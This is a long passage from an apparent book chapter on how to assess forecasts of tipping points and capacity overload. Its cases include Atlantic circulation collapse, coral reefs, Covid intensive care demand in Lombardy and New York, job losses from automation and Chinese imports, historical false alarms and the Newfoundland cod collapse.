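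Van Westen and colleagues conclude that the circulation has no specific warming threshold, at least in the range they examined. Anastasia Romanou, who reviewed the work for the journal, preferred to say that the threshold depends on the rate. "If there is tipping behavior, there is a critical threshold," she wrote in the published *Peer Review File*, though not a universal one. The lack of a single threshold is therefore no reason for relief, because warming that is too fast could still tip the circulation. To describe a threshold that depends on the rate, researchers would need to know the critical amount of warming at each rate. With only three runs, the slowest dangerous rate could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2.5 ppm a year.

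Speed isn't the only factor that affects the threshold, either. A third reviewer noted that the model's circulation collapsed at 2.2°C in a moderate emissions scenario and at 2.8°C in a high one, although greenhouse gases rise faster in the high one. The scenarios also differ in methane and air pollution, which affect the circulation. This reviewer at first doubted that the researchers had isolated the effect of speed, but was convinced after they added runs at other speeds.

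The 2°C figure also depends on a correction. Without any warming, the model's circulation collapses only if about 0.5 million cubic metres of extra fresh water enter the North Atlantic every second, some 65 times Greenland's present melt. The real circulation is probably closer to its threshold than the model's, so van Westen and colleagues added 0.45 million cubic metres a second throughout their runs. When they added 0.18 million instead, the circulation recovered in the moderate emissions scenario.

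The threshold is in a very different place in a simpler climate model, CLIMBER-X. If carbon dioxide stays constant for long enough, this model's circulation is stronger at higher concentrations, up to at least sixteen times the pre-industrial level. Terpstra, Falkena and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-dependent Tipping of the AMOC under CO2 increase*, found that the circulation can still collapse while carbon dioxide is rising, but that takes a rise of 2% a year to at least seven times the pre-industrial level, or roughly 2,000 ppm. Speed matters in both models, but the circulation collapses at about today's rate of increase in one and needs more than four times today's concentration to collapse in the other. Terpstra and colleagues think that extra fresh water could lower the dangerous carbon dioxide level, so the correction may explain some of the difference between the models.

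Van Westen and colleagues also derive a critical rate for the real ocean, 0.29°C of warming per decade, which is within the range of projected warming. They start from other model results suggesting that a collapse could begin at 2.5°C, around 2060. The world is now at about 1.5°C, and one more degree in 35 years is 0.29°C per decade. But this is only the average rate of warming between now and an assumed date. To call it a critical rate, researchers would also have to show that the circulation survives slower warming to the same temperature. In Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat*, the oceanographer Jenny Mecking, who was not involved, says that the study alone can't set a safe limit on how fast carbon dioxide increases.

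### Early-warning signals

Researchers also look for signs of an approaching threshold in measurements of the real ocean. As a system nears a level threshold, its valley gets shallower, and the ball takes longer to roll back after a nudge. Scientists call this critical slowing down. Because disturbances last longer, each year's value resembles the previous year's more closely. The swings also get wider, because new disturbances add to ones that have not yet faded.

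Suppose a system keeps a share *φ* of each disturbance from one year to the next. The correlation between neighbouring years is then *φ*, and the variance, which measures how widely the system swings, is proportional to 1/(1 − *φ*²). A system that keeps half of each disturbance has a variance of 1.3 units. If it keeps 90%, the variance is 5.3, and at 99% it is 50. The method is attractive because researchers can look for rising correlation and variance without knowing much about the system.

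In 2023 Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen went further and used such changes to estimate when the circulation would tip. No long record of the circulation itself exists, so they used sea surface temperatures in the North Atlantic as a stand-in. They estimated that it would tip around the middle of this century.

Their method assumes a simple equation for tipping and steadily rising pressure. Under those assumptions, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the tipping point. Suppose a system closed 50% of a gap per year in 1900 and 40% in 2000. The squares are 0.25 and 0.16, so the line reaches zero in 2178. An error of five percentage points in the 2000 figure would move that date to 2096 if the true rate was 35%, or to 2426 if it was 45%.

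Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the Ditlevsens' method on artificial records. They generated 10,000 records from a system that could not tip, and the method gave a tipping date for every one because it assumes that a tipping point is coming. It performed well on records from a system that fitted its assumptions exactly. But when the random disturbances became more persistent over time, as they may in the real climate, its dates were too early.

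The ocean data add more uncertainty. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, so the researchers who compile the records have to fill the gaps. In the record the Ditlevsens used, this smooths out early swings, so part of the later increase in variance is artificial. Ben-Yami and colleagues applied the same method to other temperature records and got dates as late as the 3000s. With a different stand-in for the circulation, some dates fell after the year 4700. Once they accounted for the uncertainty in the data, the possible dates ran from 2050 to infinity.

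After allowing for the same uncertainties, they still found significant evidence that the system recovers more slowly than it used to. This warning sign suggests the circulation has become less stable, but it doesn't prove that a threshold lies ahead, because recovery can also slow down in a system that has only one possible state.

### Warnings when change is fast

If the danger is a critical rate, the valley may never get shallower, in which case the usual signals won't appear. Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin (2026), in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping*, tested this with a model that divides the ocean into a few large boxes. They increased the flow of fresh water over 100 years, held it at its peak for 300, and reduced it over another 200. The peak was below the level at which the strong circulation disappears. Without random disturbances, the circulation survived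 this schedule, but it collapsed if the peak lasted 400 years.

They then added random disturbances, so that some runs of the 300-year schedule collapsed and others did not, and compared 100 of each. They scored each warning signal by how well it separated the two groups, with 0.5 for a coin flip and 1 for perfect separation. The recovery rate's score stayed near 0.5 and ended slightly below it.

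Ritchie and colleagues proposed measuring how far the system is from the boundary between states that will recover and states that will collapse. This indicator was no better than chance during the first century but was nearly perfect by year 400, when the fresh water began to decrease. The saltiness of the northern ocean did almost as well, provided the researchers already knew which value to treat as dangerous. Calculating the new indicator requires the system's equations, its present state and the whole future course of the pressure, which for the real Atlantic means knowing future emissions.

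Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, fit a simplified description of how a system responds to outside pressure and watched for growing errors, which can mean that the system has stopped keeping up. They tested this method on ten runs of a NASA climate model with the same emissions. The circulation stayed fairly strong in eight runs and became much weaker in two. The errors rose markedly in those two runs around 2150, while a standard warning signal, the correlation between neighbouring years, showed no consistent rise.

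Two weakened runs are a very small sample. Nathaniel and colleagues also note that a rise can be hard to interpret without runs that did not tip for comparison, and we can observe only one Atlantic. The split between the ten runs makes the weakening hard to date. The model and emissions were the same in every run, and chance determined which ones weakened, so a forecaster could have given at most a probability in advance.

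### The search for thresholds in ecology

Ecologists can study many lakes, forests and reefs, which ought to make thresholds easier to find. In 2020 Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues combined 36 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. These contained 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser, fishing and habitat loss.

They first asked whether stronger pressure changed the response, and it did in 23 of the 36. They then looked for a change in the spread of responses, which should widen where some ecosystems have crossed a threshold and others have not. The spread changed significantly in eight, but only three of those changes fitted the idea of a new kind of response above a threshold. Those three concerned the effects of land use on mammals, warming on corals, and fertiliser on soil and water microbes. Finally, they checked whether responses formed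 two separate groups, as they would if ecosystems switched between two states, and found this in none of the 36.

Hillebrand and colleagues also tested their methods on simulated data with built-in thresholds, and the tests usually found them when the data had no random variation. With moderate variation, the test for two groups failed completely, and the test for spread soon lost most of its power unless every ecosystem had the same threshold. The low count of three is therefore weak evidence that thresholds are rare, because ecosystems with many thresholds could have produced similar data.

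Pooling data from many systems can hide their individual thresholds. Suppose ten lakes each turn from clear to murky at a different level of pollution, the first at level 1, the second at level 2, and so on up to 10. Every lake changes abruptly, but the share of murky lakes rises by 10 percentage points at each level, so a chart of all ten shows a straight line.

Hillebrand and colleagues concluded that managers should stop expecting thresholds to show how much pressure is safe. In idw's *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), Hillebrand warns that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small changes that add up. The data support this concern, since some ecosystems responded strongly even to the weakest pressures.

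Four researchers defended thresholds in a reply in the same journal. They pointed to experiments and observations in which particular ecosystems changed abruptly, and argued that pooled data can't overturn this evidence. *Special feature*, an overview of long-term studies, also describes several past ecosystem reorganisations that researchers found in sediments. The four added that a threshold can be useful even if its position is uncertain. In experiments, for example, people who shared a resource avoided overusing it once they knew a threshold existed.

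Both sides accept that it is hard to predict where a threshold lies in a particular ecosystem. They disagree about what managers should do given this uncertainty, and both have a point. A lake manager who knows that similar lakes have turned murky has good reason to leave a wide margin, but no reason to believe that pollution below the margin is harmless.

Very uncertain limits are also hard to check afterwards. *Non-linear changes in modelled terrestrial ecosystems subjected to perturbations* describes a proposed global limit for biodiversity of between 30% and 90% of the original number of plants and animals. Much of the world's land has already fallen below 90%, the cautious end of that range, yet most ecosystems still function. Either the damage takes time to appear or the 90% figure is too strict, and the present state of the land fits both explanations.

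### Have coral reefs passed their tipping point?

Reef-building corals get most of their food from algae that live in their tissue. In hot water they expel the algae and turn white, and many die if the heat lasts. In October 2025 a report that drew on more than 160 scientists announced that warm-water reefs were the first part of the Earth system to reach a tipping point, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025). Tim Lenton, who led the report, said the scientists were "almost certain" that reefs had crossed it, as quoted in Dawn's *World’s coral reefs crossing survival limit, experts warn* (2025).

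McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, put the tipping point between 1 and 1.5°C of global warming, with a central estimate of 1.2°C. Warming was then about 1.35°C. If the tipping point were equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the chance that the world had passed it would be 70%. If values near 1.2°C were more likely and the probability fell in a straight line to zero at both ends, the chance would be 85%. The scientists needed evidence besides the temperature to call the crossing "almost certain".

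Warming was already above 1.2°C when McField and colleagues published their previous report in 2023, but they made no such announcement then. They explain that they had not been sure how soon warming would pass the top of the range. In 2024 average warming for the year exceeded 1.5°C, and between 2023 and 2025 a global heatwave exposed more than 80% of reefs to temperatures that cause bleaching. They expect long-term warming to reach 1.5°C within a decade. Their judgement is therefore partly about warming that hasn't happened yet, and they say that not everything is lost.

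Some researchers think the announcement went too far. *Have Coral Reefs Passed Their Thermal Tipping Points?*, an article in the diving magazine X-Ray Mag, reports that they urge caution about declaring a global collapse and cite three new studies that found signs of resilience. Others think the damage matters more than the label. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025), Pep Canadell of the Global Carbon Project sets aside "the controversy over what is and is not a tipping point" and stresses that the impacts grow every year.

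Later surveys have not settled the question. The News International's *Coral reefs facing 'irreversible decline' as global recovery windows collapse, study warns* (2026) describes an assessment based on 21 million observations from about 37,000 sites. The assessment found that living hard coral covered 9.5% less of the seabed than its historical average. This loss could be the start of a collapse that would continue even if warming stopped, or a gradual decline that would stop when warming did. To tell which, scientists would have to observe reefs at a steady temperature, but the temperature keeps rising.

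The same assessment gives a better reason for concern, which is that damaging events now return before recovering corals can mature and reproduce (Lyne, 2026, *Coral recovery time cut short by warming oceans*). A reef that needs ten years to recover can survive a severe heatwave every fifteen years, but it shrinks if one comes every five. The 1.2°C figure is therefore partly a stand-in for how often heatwaves strike. The interval a reef can survive also depends on its species and on local pollution and fishing, so individual reefs will probably fail at different temperatures, like the ten lakes. Another assessment puts 96% of the 127 major reef ecosystems at risk of collapse by 2075 (Tomassoni, 2026, *Most of the World’s Shallow Coral Reefs Could Collapse*).

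### From a threshold to a date

Researchers need separate evidence to show that a threshold exists, to estimate where it lies, and to predict when a system will cross it. One case in which a small difference in pressure or speed led to a very different result can be enough to show that a threshold exists. To locate it, researchers need results from both sides of the threshold, in the same system or in others that closely resemble it. To date the crossing, they also need to know how fast the pressure will rise. The collapse comes later than the crossing, because reefs and ocean currents take time to respond.

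There is good evidence that severe heat kills corals, and the estimated range for their threshold is 0.5°C wide. Several models show that the Atlantic circulation could collapse, but the published range for that threshold is 6.6°C wide. If the world warms by 0.3°C per decade, it would take about 17 years to cross the coral range and 220 years to cross the Atlantic range. These figures assume that the ranges are right and that a single temperature can describe each threshold.

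A claim about a date should therefore come with the threshold's location, a forecast of the pressure and an allowance for delay. If any of these is missing, the date is a guess, although the danger may still be real. Ben-Yami and colleagues' range, for example, extends to infinity but starts in 2050. The forecast also depends on what people do. If they cut emissions quickly, the dates for reefs and the Atlantic move later, and some crossings may never happen.

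## Work out what happens once capacity is exceeded

Good evidence for when capacity will be exceeded isn't enough to judge how much harm will follow. The office clerk described earlier could clear a year's backlog in another year, but a patient who can't breathe needs a ventilator immediately. We also need to know who is affected by the excess, how long it lasts, whether anyone can clear the backlog afterwards, and which losses are permanent. The answers can differ between two hospitals in one city, or between a country and one of its towns.

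### Lombardy

On 20 February 2020, a hospital in the Italian region of Lombardy found the new coronavirus in an intensive care patient nobody had thought was at risk. *Critical Care Utilization for the COVID-19 Outbreak in Lombardy, Italy* (Grasselli, Pesenti and Cecconi, 2020) reports that the region had about 720 intensive care beds. In winter 85 to 90% of them are usually full, which leaves roughly 70 to 110 free.

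Hospitals cancelled non-urgent procedures and had 482 intensive care beds ready for Covid patients within 18 days. By 7 March they had admitted 556 such patients, and 359 were still in intensive care. Grasselli and colleagues projected that total admissions would reach 869 by 20 March if growth was linear and 14,542 if it was exponential. The actual total was 1,593 by 18 March, so the exponential forecast was far too high. But even the linear forecast implied more patients than the region could easily treat, so the doctors didn't need to know which forecast was right to conclude that extra beds would not be enough.

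On 3 April, Lombardy had 1,381 Covid patients in intensive care. *Forecasting national and regional level intensive care unit bed demand during COVID-19* (Gitto, Di Mauro and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the region was 513 beds short that day. This figure doesn't count people turned away, and it assumes that other patients still filled half as many beds as the region had before the crisis. The number of patients may also understate the need, because some regions did not admit people who were unlikely to survive.

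On the same day, Italy as a whole had 1,832 more intensive care beds than its Covid patients needed. Every region had added beds, and the southern regions had 1,574 available for 455 patients. Lombardy had been sending patients elsewhere since 8 March, but too few to close the gap.

### New York

New York State had 53,000 hospital beds, 3,000 of them in intensive care. On 24 March 2020, Governor Andrew Cuomo said the state might need 140,000 hospital beds and 40,000 intensive care beds (CNN, 2020). At the peak in mid-April, hospitals had 18,825 Covid patients, 5,225 of them in intensive care, according to the New York State Department of Health's *COVID-19 and Hospitals* (2020). An emergency hospital in a Manhattan convention centre treated 1,095 people in all, and a navy hospital ship treated 182. Three other sites with 2,162 beds never opened.

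| | Beds before the crisis | Highest forecast | Covid patients near the peak | Patients as a share of old beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardy, intensive care | 720 to 861 (sources differ) | 14,542 admissions | 1,381 | 160 to 190% |
| New York, intensive care | 3,000 | 40,000 beds | 5,225 | 174% |
| New York, all beds | 53,000 | 140,000 beds | 18,825 | 36% |

New York exceeded its old intensive care capacity by about as much as Lombardy did. People often cite it as a case where the feared surge didn't come, but that is true only of hospital beds overall. Its hospitals coped by turning operating rooms and other spaces into intensive care units. One group of eleven hospitals, which normally had 420 intensive care beds, had about 760 Covid patients in intensive care, according to the *Harvard Medical School Department of Global Health and Social Medicine COVID-19 seminar*.

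### What extra beds buy

Suppose a region has 1,000 patients and 8,000 beds, and the number of patients doubles every three days. The beds fill after three doublings, or nine days. Doubling the number of beds to 16,000 delays this by one more doubling, or three days. In general, the time gained by adding beds is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(new total beds ÷ old total beds).

| Beds | Days until full, doubling every 3 days | Days until full, doubling every 6 days |
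|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 9 | 18 |
| 16,000 | 12 | 24 |
| 24,000 | 14 | 28 |

The first 8,000 extra beds delay the shortage by three days, and the next 8,000 delay it by less than two. Slowing the spread so that patients double every six days delays the shortage by nine days without any new beds, and doubles the delay that each new bed provides. *The effects of containment measures in the Italian outbreak of COVID-19* calls adding beds a "linear response" to exponential demand. Still, three days can matter if restrictions are about to work. *Impact of a Nationwide Lockdown on SARS-CoV-2 Transmissibility, Italy* estimates that in most regions the lockdown took up to two weeks to bring transmission below the level at which an epidemic grows.

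Capacity can also fall while the bed count stays the same. Cuomo said on 28 March that patients normally spend three or four days on a ventilator, but Covid patients spent 11 to 21 (Rev's *Governor Andrew Cuomo New York Coronavirus Briefing Transcript March 28* (2020)). If each patient needs a ventilator for four days, 100 ventilators can take 25 new patients a day, but if each needs one for sixteen days, they can take only about six.

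### Why New York's projections were too high

New York had about 7,000 Covid patients in hospital on 28 March. If that number had kept doubling every three days, it would have passed 53,000 in nine days and reached 140,000 in thirteen. Instead it doubled about every ten or eleven days and took fifteen days to reach 18,825. The slowdown had already begun when Cuomo gave the highest projection on Tuesday 24 March. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that hospitalisations were doubling every two days on the Sunday before and every 4.7 days by that Tuesday.

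People were meeting less, though it is hard to know how much the governor's order closing most workplaces contributed. Harris (2020), in *The Curve Is Already Flattening in NYC*, found that the city's reported cases stopped growing exponentially around 21 March, just as the order took effect. Infected people need days to develop symptoms and get a test, so the order could hardly have caused the change so quickly. Either people had started to keep apart earlier, or testing couldn't keep up with infections. *2020 Hindsight*, from the Empire Center, a think tank critical of the state's response, argues that infections had probably peaked by the time of the order.

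The models also overestimated how many infected people would need hospital care. ProPublica's *How America's Hospitals Survived the First Wave of the Coronavirus* reports that early models from the University of Washington assumed more than 11 hospitalisations for each death. The university cut this to about seven in early April, and the real ratio turned out to be around four. On 1 April its model projected over 70,000 patients in New York for 10 April, but the actual number was 18,569 (The New York Times' *Virus Deaths Mount, but N.Y. Avoids Predicted Surge at Hospitals So Far* (2020)). Changes in behaviour after 1 April can't explain much of that error, because people usually become ill enough for hospital a week or more after infection.

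Hospitals also found more room than the models allowed for. Northwell Health, a chain of 17 New York hospitals, went from 4,000 beds to 6,000 in two weeks and had about 5,500 patients at its peak. It had cancelled planned operations and discharged several thousand people beforehand. Across the country, visits to emergency rooms fell by 42%, partly because people with real emergencies stayed at home. That freed beds, but some of those people may have died for lack of treatment.

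The projection of 140,000 was partly *averted* and partly *failed*. Cuomo called it a "worst case scenario" that slower spread might prevent, and spread did slow. But the projection can't have prompted the order, which came first, and it was too high partly because of wrong assumptions about the disease.

New York's shortages were short and local. In the third week of March, patients inundated Elmhurst Hospital in Queens while other hospitals had room, and the state had no system for sharing the load. It set one up on 30 March and helped move nearly 1,450 patients. By August only 540 Covid patients were in hospital, and surgeons could work through postponed operations, although some of those patients had got worse while waiting. The epidemic also did harm that could not be undone. Empire Center counts almost 23,000 deaths in New York City in three months, 0.3% of the population. Many of these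 people would have died even with unlimited beds, so the absence of a general bed shortage is a poor measure of how much harm the epidemic did.

### Two speeds in Keynes's definition

Workers can also be in the wrong place for the available capacity, and they are harder to move than patients. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes defined technological unemployment as the result of labour-saving discoveries "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour." This is an outpacing claim about the job market because it compares two speeds. Keynes thought the problem was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment."

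For whole countries, the record since then mostly supports him. Farms now employ less than 2% of American workers, after the long movement out of farming described earlier. Yet the number of Americans with jobs rose from about 48 million in 1929 to about 158 million in 2019, and unemployment was below 4% in both years. It reached about a quarter of the workforce in the Depression, but most economists blame that on a collapse in spending and banking, not on machines. Over decades, new uses for labour have kept up with the saving of labour. However, the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and a national total can't show whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones.

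### Britain's handloom weavers

In the 1780s, factory spinning made cotton yarn cheap, which at first created more work for weavers. The number of handloom weavers in Britain rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820 (Allen 2017, *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*). For about twenty years from the late 1790s, a good weaver earned much more than a building labourer. Allen argues that this high pay led to the weavers' ruin by making even an inefficient power loom profitable to develop.

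Power looms wove about 5% of cotton cloth in 1815 and 95% by 1845. If careers last forty years and nobody new joins a trade, retirement alone shrinks it by three-quarters in thirty years. But retirement didn't protect the pay of those who stayed. Manufacturers paid handloom weavers by the piece, so their pay fell when power looms made cloth cheaper. Allen dates the collapse in wages to the 1820s and the loss of jobs to the 1830s and 1840s, so weavers could lose most of their income while they still had work.

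Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) find in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Power looms still wove little cloth in those years, while the number of handloom weavers was rising to its peak, so competition among the weavers probably explains part of the fall.

Real wages for British workers in general began to rise around the 1840s, when a weaver who was 25 in 1815 would have been at least 50. Acemoglu and Johnson quote a judgement that, by many estimates, adjusting to the Industrial Revolution took longer than an average working lifetime.

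### American districts and Chinese imports

China's manufactured exports surged after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and economists have studied the effect on American workers in unusual detail. Although the cause was trade rather than technology, the surge tested the same capacity to find new uses for labour. Gordon Hanson, one of the researchers, told Planet Money that economists had expected few problems. The American economy creates and destroys millions of jobs every year, so they thought it could move a couple of million factory workers to other industries.

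Hanson, David Autor and David Dorn compared commuting zones, groups of counties where people both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure to Chinese imports from its mix of industries and the growth of those imports in each industry. If furniture imports rise by $50,000 for every American furniture worker, a zone where 20% of workers make furniture has an exposure of $10,000 per worker, and one where 2% do has an exposure of $1,000. If employment falls further in the first zone, imports may be the reason.

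Imports may also rise because American factories are failing. If furniture factories were failing anyway, shops would import more furniture to replace their output. The researchers therefore used only the part of import growth that they could predict from China's sales of the same goods to other rich countries. Those sales reflect China's growing ability to export and are less likely to reflect problems in American factories.

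Planet Money reports an estimate that trade with China destroyed about 1.5 million American manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, a quarter of all manufacturing jobs lost in that period. That averages fewer than 90,000 jobs a year in a country with well over 100 million, but the losses were concentrated in small and medium-sized communities.

Import growth levelled off around 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that employment and income per person were still lower in the more exposed zones in 2019. From 2000, import competition reduced the share of people with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points, 55% of the observed fall. About 86% of these lost jobs showed up as lower overall employment, so few were replaced by jobs in other industries. Autor and colleagues also found that earnings fell more among low-wage workers. Even with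 generous estimates of how much people saved through cheaper goods, average real income fell outright in a substantial fraction of zones.

People were expected to move to places with more work, but Bertrand (2021), commenting on the study, noted that they mostly did not. The long decline in how often Americans move, described earlier as evidence against Toffler, made this local problem harder to solve.

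### What the critics dispute

The main criticism is of the national total. Suppose employment falls by 3% in an exposed zone and rises by 1% in an unexposed one. The comparison gives a gap of four percentage points, but it can't show whether imports lowered employment by four points in the first zone, or lowered it by three there and raised it by one in the second. To get a national figure such as 1.5 million, researchers have to assume that imports had no effect in a zone with no exposure. Yet cheap imported parts can help American firms expand, and growing trade can create export jobs. Economists who include such gains usually find smaller national losses, and some find a net gain.

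A second criticism is that other things were hurting the same places, including automation and the recession that began in 2007. The researchers partly answer this by comparing zones with similar amounts of manufacturing but different products. The recession is still a problem for the claim about how long the harm lasted, since a town weakened by imports may have stayed poor because the recession hit it next.

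Finally, zones that make similar products tend to rise and fall together, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated zones would. Accounting for this widens the margins of error. These objections make the national total quite uncertain, but they cast much less doubt on the finding that exposed places did worse than others.

The same three economists and two colleagues later followed individual workers in *Places versus People* (2025). The number of jobs in exposed places recovered after 2010, but the share of residents with a job did not. Most of the new jobs were in services such as health care and retail, and they went largely to young people and immigrants. Former factory workers mostly stayed where they were, without fully recovering their lost earnings.

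### Nation, district or generation

"Chinese imports will destroy jobs faster than Americans can replace them" can therefore mean at least three things.

| Group | What to count | Result by 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The nation | The share of all Americans aged 25 to 54 with a job | About 81.5% in 2000 and 80% in 2019, so the claim largely *failed* |
| Exposed districts | The share of residents with a job, compared with similar but less exposed districts | Still lower, so the claim was *vindicated* |
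| The original workers | The earnings of people who had factory jobs there in 2000, wherever they work now | Not fully recovered, so the claim was *vindicated* |

A forecaster has to say whether a group means the same people throughout. A district's employment can recover because a 22-year-old becomes a nurse, even though a 50-year-old who used to make furniture still has no work. A study of places counts one job lost and one gained, while a study of people also records the furniture worker's loss.

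The claim should also specify a time period that suits the group. Ten years is short in the history of a national economy, but it is a quarter of a forty-year career, and a worker who loses a job at 55 may never get another. Someone who predicts that AI will cause only temporary unemployment should say how many years it will last and how old the affected workers will be.

It also helps to ask what could connect spare capacity with the people who need it. New York needed ambulances and a central office that tracked which hospitals had room. A furniture worker may need training, a buyer for a house in a declining town, and an employer elsewhere willing to hire a 50-year-old. If the forecast relies on people moving or retraining, past rates show how many are likely to do so in time.

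## Compare the claim with past warnings

People who can't find an error in a warning's arithmetic often reply that people have always made such warnings and have always been wrong. In arguments about AI, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others, has used the popular example of coffee. The argument is that kings once feared coffee houses would destroy the social order, but society survived, so fears of AI will come to nothing too.

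The writer Scott Alexander suggests that this argument might be an existence proof, showing that people can be worried and mistaken. But that would refute only someone who is completely certain that AI is dangerous, and few people are. Alexander admits that his own side argues in the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake is a single example, like the king's, and is equally weak evidence about AI.

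Someone might instead cite coffee as one of a long list of panics that came to nothing. Alexander replies that there is also a list of dangers people feared too little, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone who relies on the first list has to show that it is longer than the second, and he doubts that anyone has.

Coffee might also be one small piece of evidence among many. Its weight then depends on how someone found it. Suppose history contains twenty warnings, and we don't know whether fifteen or five were false. Someone who looks for a false one will find it either way, so the example doesn't help us decide. If we draw a warning at random and it turns out to be false, that favours fifteen over five by three to one.

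Coffee is a bad example of a groundless fear, because it was reasonable for a king to fear coffee houses. Charles II tried to close England's coffee houses in December 1675 because people criticised the government in them, but he gave up within two weeks. Alexander points out that political organising in coffee houses later contributed to the revolution of 1688 and to the French Revolution.

### What a run of false alarms can show

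Ben Landau-Taylor's April 2026 Palladium essay, *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, makes a much better case for using the record. Since the First World War, large numbers of people have expected civilisation to end through bombing, radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution or global warming. Landau-Taylor finds a common pattern in which researchers first describe something that could destroy civilisation in principle. Some of them then loosen their assumptions and vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, and campaigners and journalists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, usually without anyone having refuted the argument.

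This explains the false alarms, which the coffee argument doesn't. If the public wants stories of doom and writers supply them whether or not the danger is close, a warning's popularity is poor evidence that it is true. But false alarms don't make real dangers any rarer. The record therefore justifies paying less attention to how many people are worried, though it doesn't refute a measurement. Landau-Taylor agrees that people should judge each claim on its technical merits.

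Repeated warnings need particular care when the pressure keeps rising. Alexander imagines a doctor who warns that a new drug might be unsafe at 100 milligrams, then at 250, then at 500. Each dose proves harmless, the patient stops listening, and 1,000 milligrams is fatal. Suppose a doctor is 90% sure that a drug becomes deadly at one of ten increasing doses, each equally likely. The first dose then has a 9% chance of killing. After five safe doses, the doctor should be only 82% sure that a deadly dose exists, but the chance that the next one kills has risen to 16% because fewer doses remain.

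The five safe doses barely count against this doctor, who never said that any one of them would kill. Ehrlich did name the decade in which he expected famines, and they didn't happen, so that counts heavily against him.

### Warnings that were right about the change

Some people argue that many old warnings look wrong only because later generations got used to the result. Machines did put textile workers out of work, and writing did weaken people's ability to recite long poems from memory, much as Socrates feared. People who have never heard a neighbour recite an epic don't miss it, and would probably rather have books.

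That defence is right about the predictions but leaves open whether the change did lasting damage. A society that replaced recitation with libraries absorbed the change under the definition of absorptive capacity used so far, even if Socrates would have disliked the result. The handloom weavers are different. Their grandchildren found factories normal, but that didn't help the weavers, and a change counts as absorbed only if the people it harmed adjust to it.

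Some warnings need two separate judgments, one on whether the predicted change happened and one on whether society failed to absorb it. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that European civilisation would be wiped out in the next war, above all by air power. Bombers did destroy whole cities, but European civilisation survived. Palladium puts the war's death toll at around 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as in the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, and estimates that newer weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths.

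### How the record gets distorted

People remember warnings that failed spectacularly. Newspapers still retell the story of the doomsday set for a Friday the thirteenth. When a warning comes true, people tend to remember the disaster and forget who predicted it. But plenty of false warnings are forgotten too, so without a full list we can't tell whether the remembered ones make past warnings look more or less accurate than they were.

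If a warning of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. A civilisation that faces ten dangers in turn, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone, survives all ten about 35% of the time. Its historians would then write that all ten warnings were false alarms. If each danger had only a 1% chance of killing everyone, the civilisation would survive about 90% of the time, and its historians would write the same thing. Philosophers disagree about whether the survivors may treat their own survival as evidence that the dangers were small. This distortion affects only warnings of extinction or something close to it. Famines and wars leave witnesses, so it doesn't excuse the failure of Ehrlich's forecast.

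Successful warnings also look false afterwards, because people acted on them and prevented the harm. Landau-Taylor's essay, for example, credits "the normal operation of industry" with replacing the chemicals that destroy ozone, though it adds that most wealthy countries required cleaner technology by law. Governments phased those chemicals out by treaty because scientists had warned about them.

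### Northern cod

People fished for cod off Newfoundland and Labrador for almost five centuries. The catch and the growth of the stock can both be measured in tonnes a year, so this claim compares quantities in the same units, which Toffler's did not. From the 1950s, factory trawlers that froze their catch on board raised the yearly catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Catches then fell steeply. In 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 miles of its coast and kept most foreign ships out. It expected the stock to recover, and its own fleet grew.

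Government scientists estimated the number of cod partly from how much trawlers caught per hour. That figure stayed high while the stock shrank, because the remaining fish crowded together and crews got better at finding them. Inshore fishermen, who worked from small boats and waited for the cod to reach the coast, caught fewer and smaller fish during the 1980s and warned that the official estimates were too high. In 1989 the scientists concluded they had overestimated the stock. They advised a catch of 125,000 tonnes, but the government, worried about jobs, allowed 235,000.

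A standard model shows how quickly such a gap can empty a fishery. A stock of *B* tonnes grows by

*rB*(1 − *B*/*K*)

tonnes a year, where *r* is its growth rate when fish are few and *K* is the largest stock the sea can support. Take *r* as 30% and *K* as 3 million tonnes, values picked so that a stock of 500,000 tonnes grows by exactly the advised 125,000. A catch of 125,000 then leaves the stock unchanged. A catch of 235,000 cuts it to 390,000 in the first year. The smaller stock grows by less, so the same catch cuts it to 257,000 in the second year and 92,000 in the third, and in the fourth there are not enough fish left to fill the quota.

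The fishermen's warning proved correct. Canada closed the fishery in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their work. Very cold water and a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat, probably made the collapse worse, but most researchers mainly blame overfishing.

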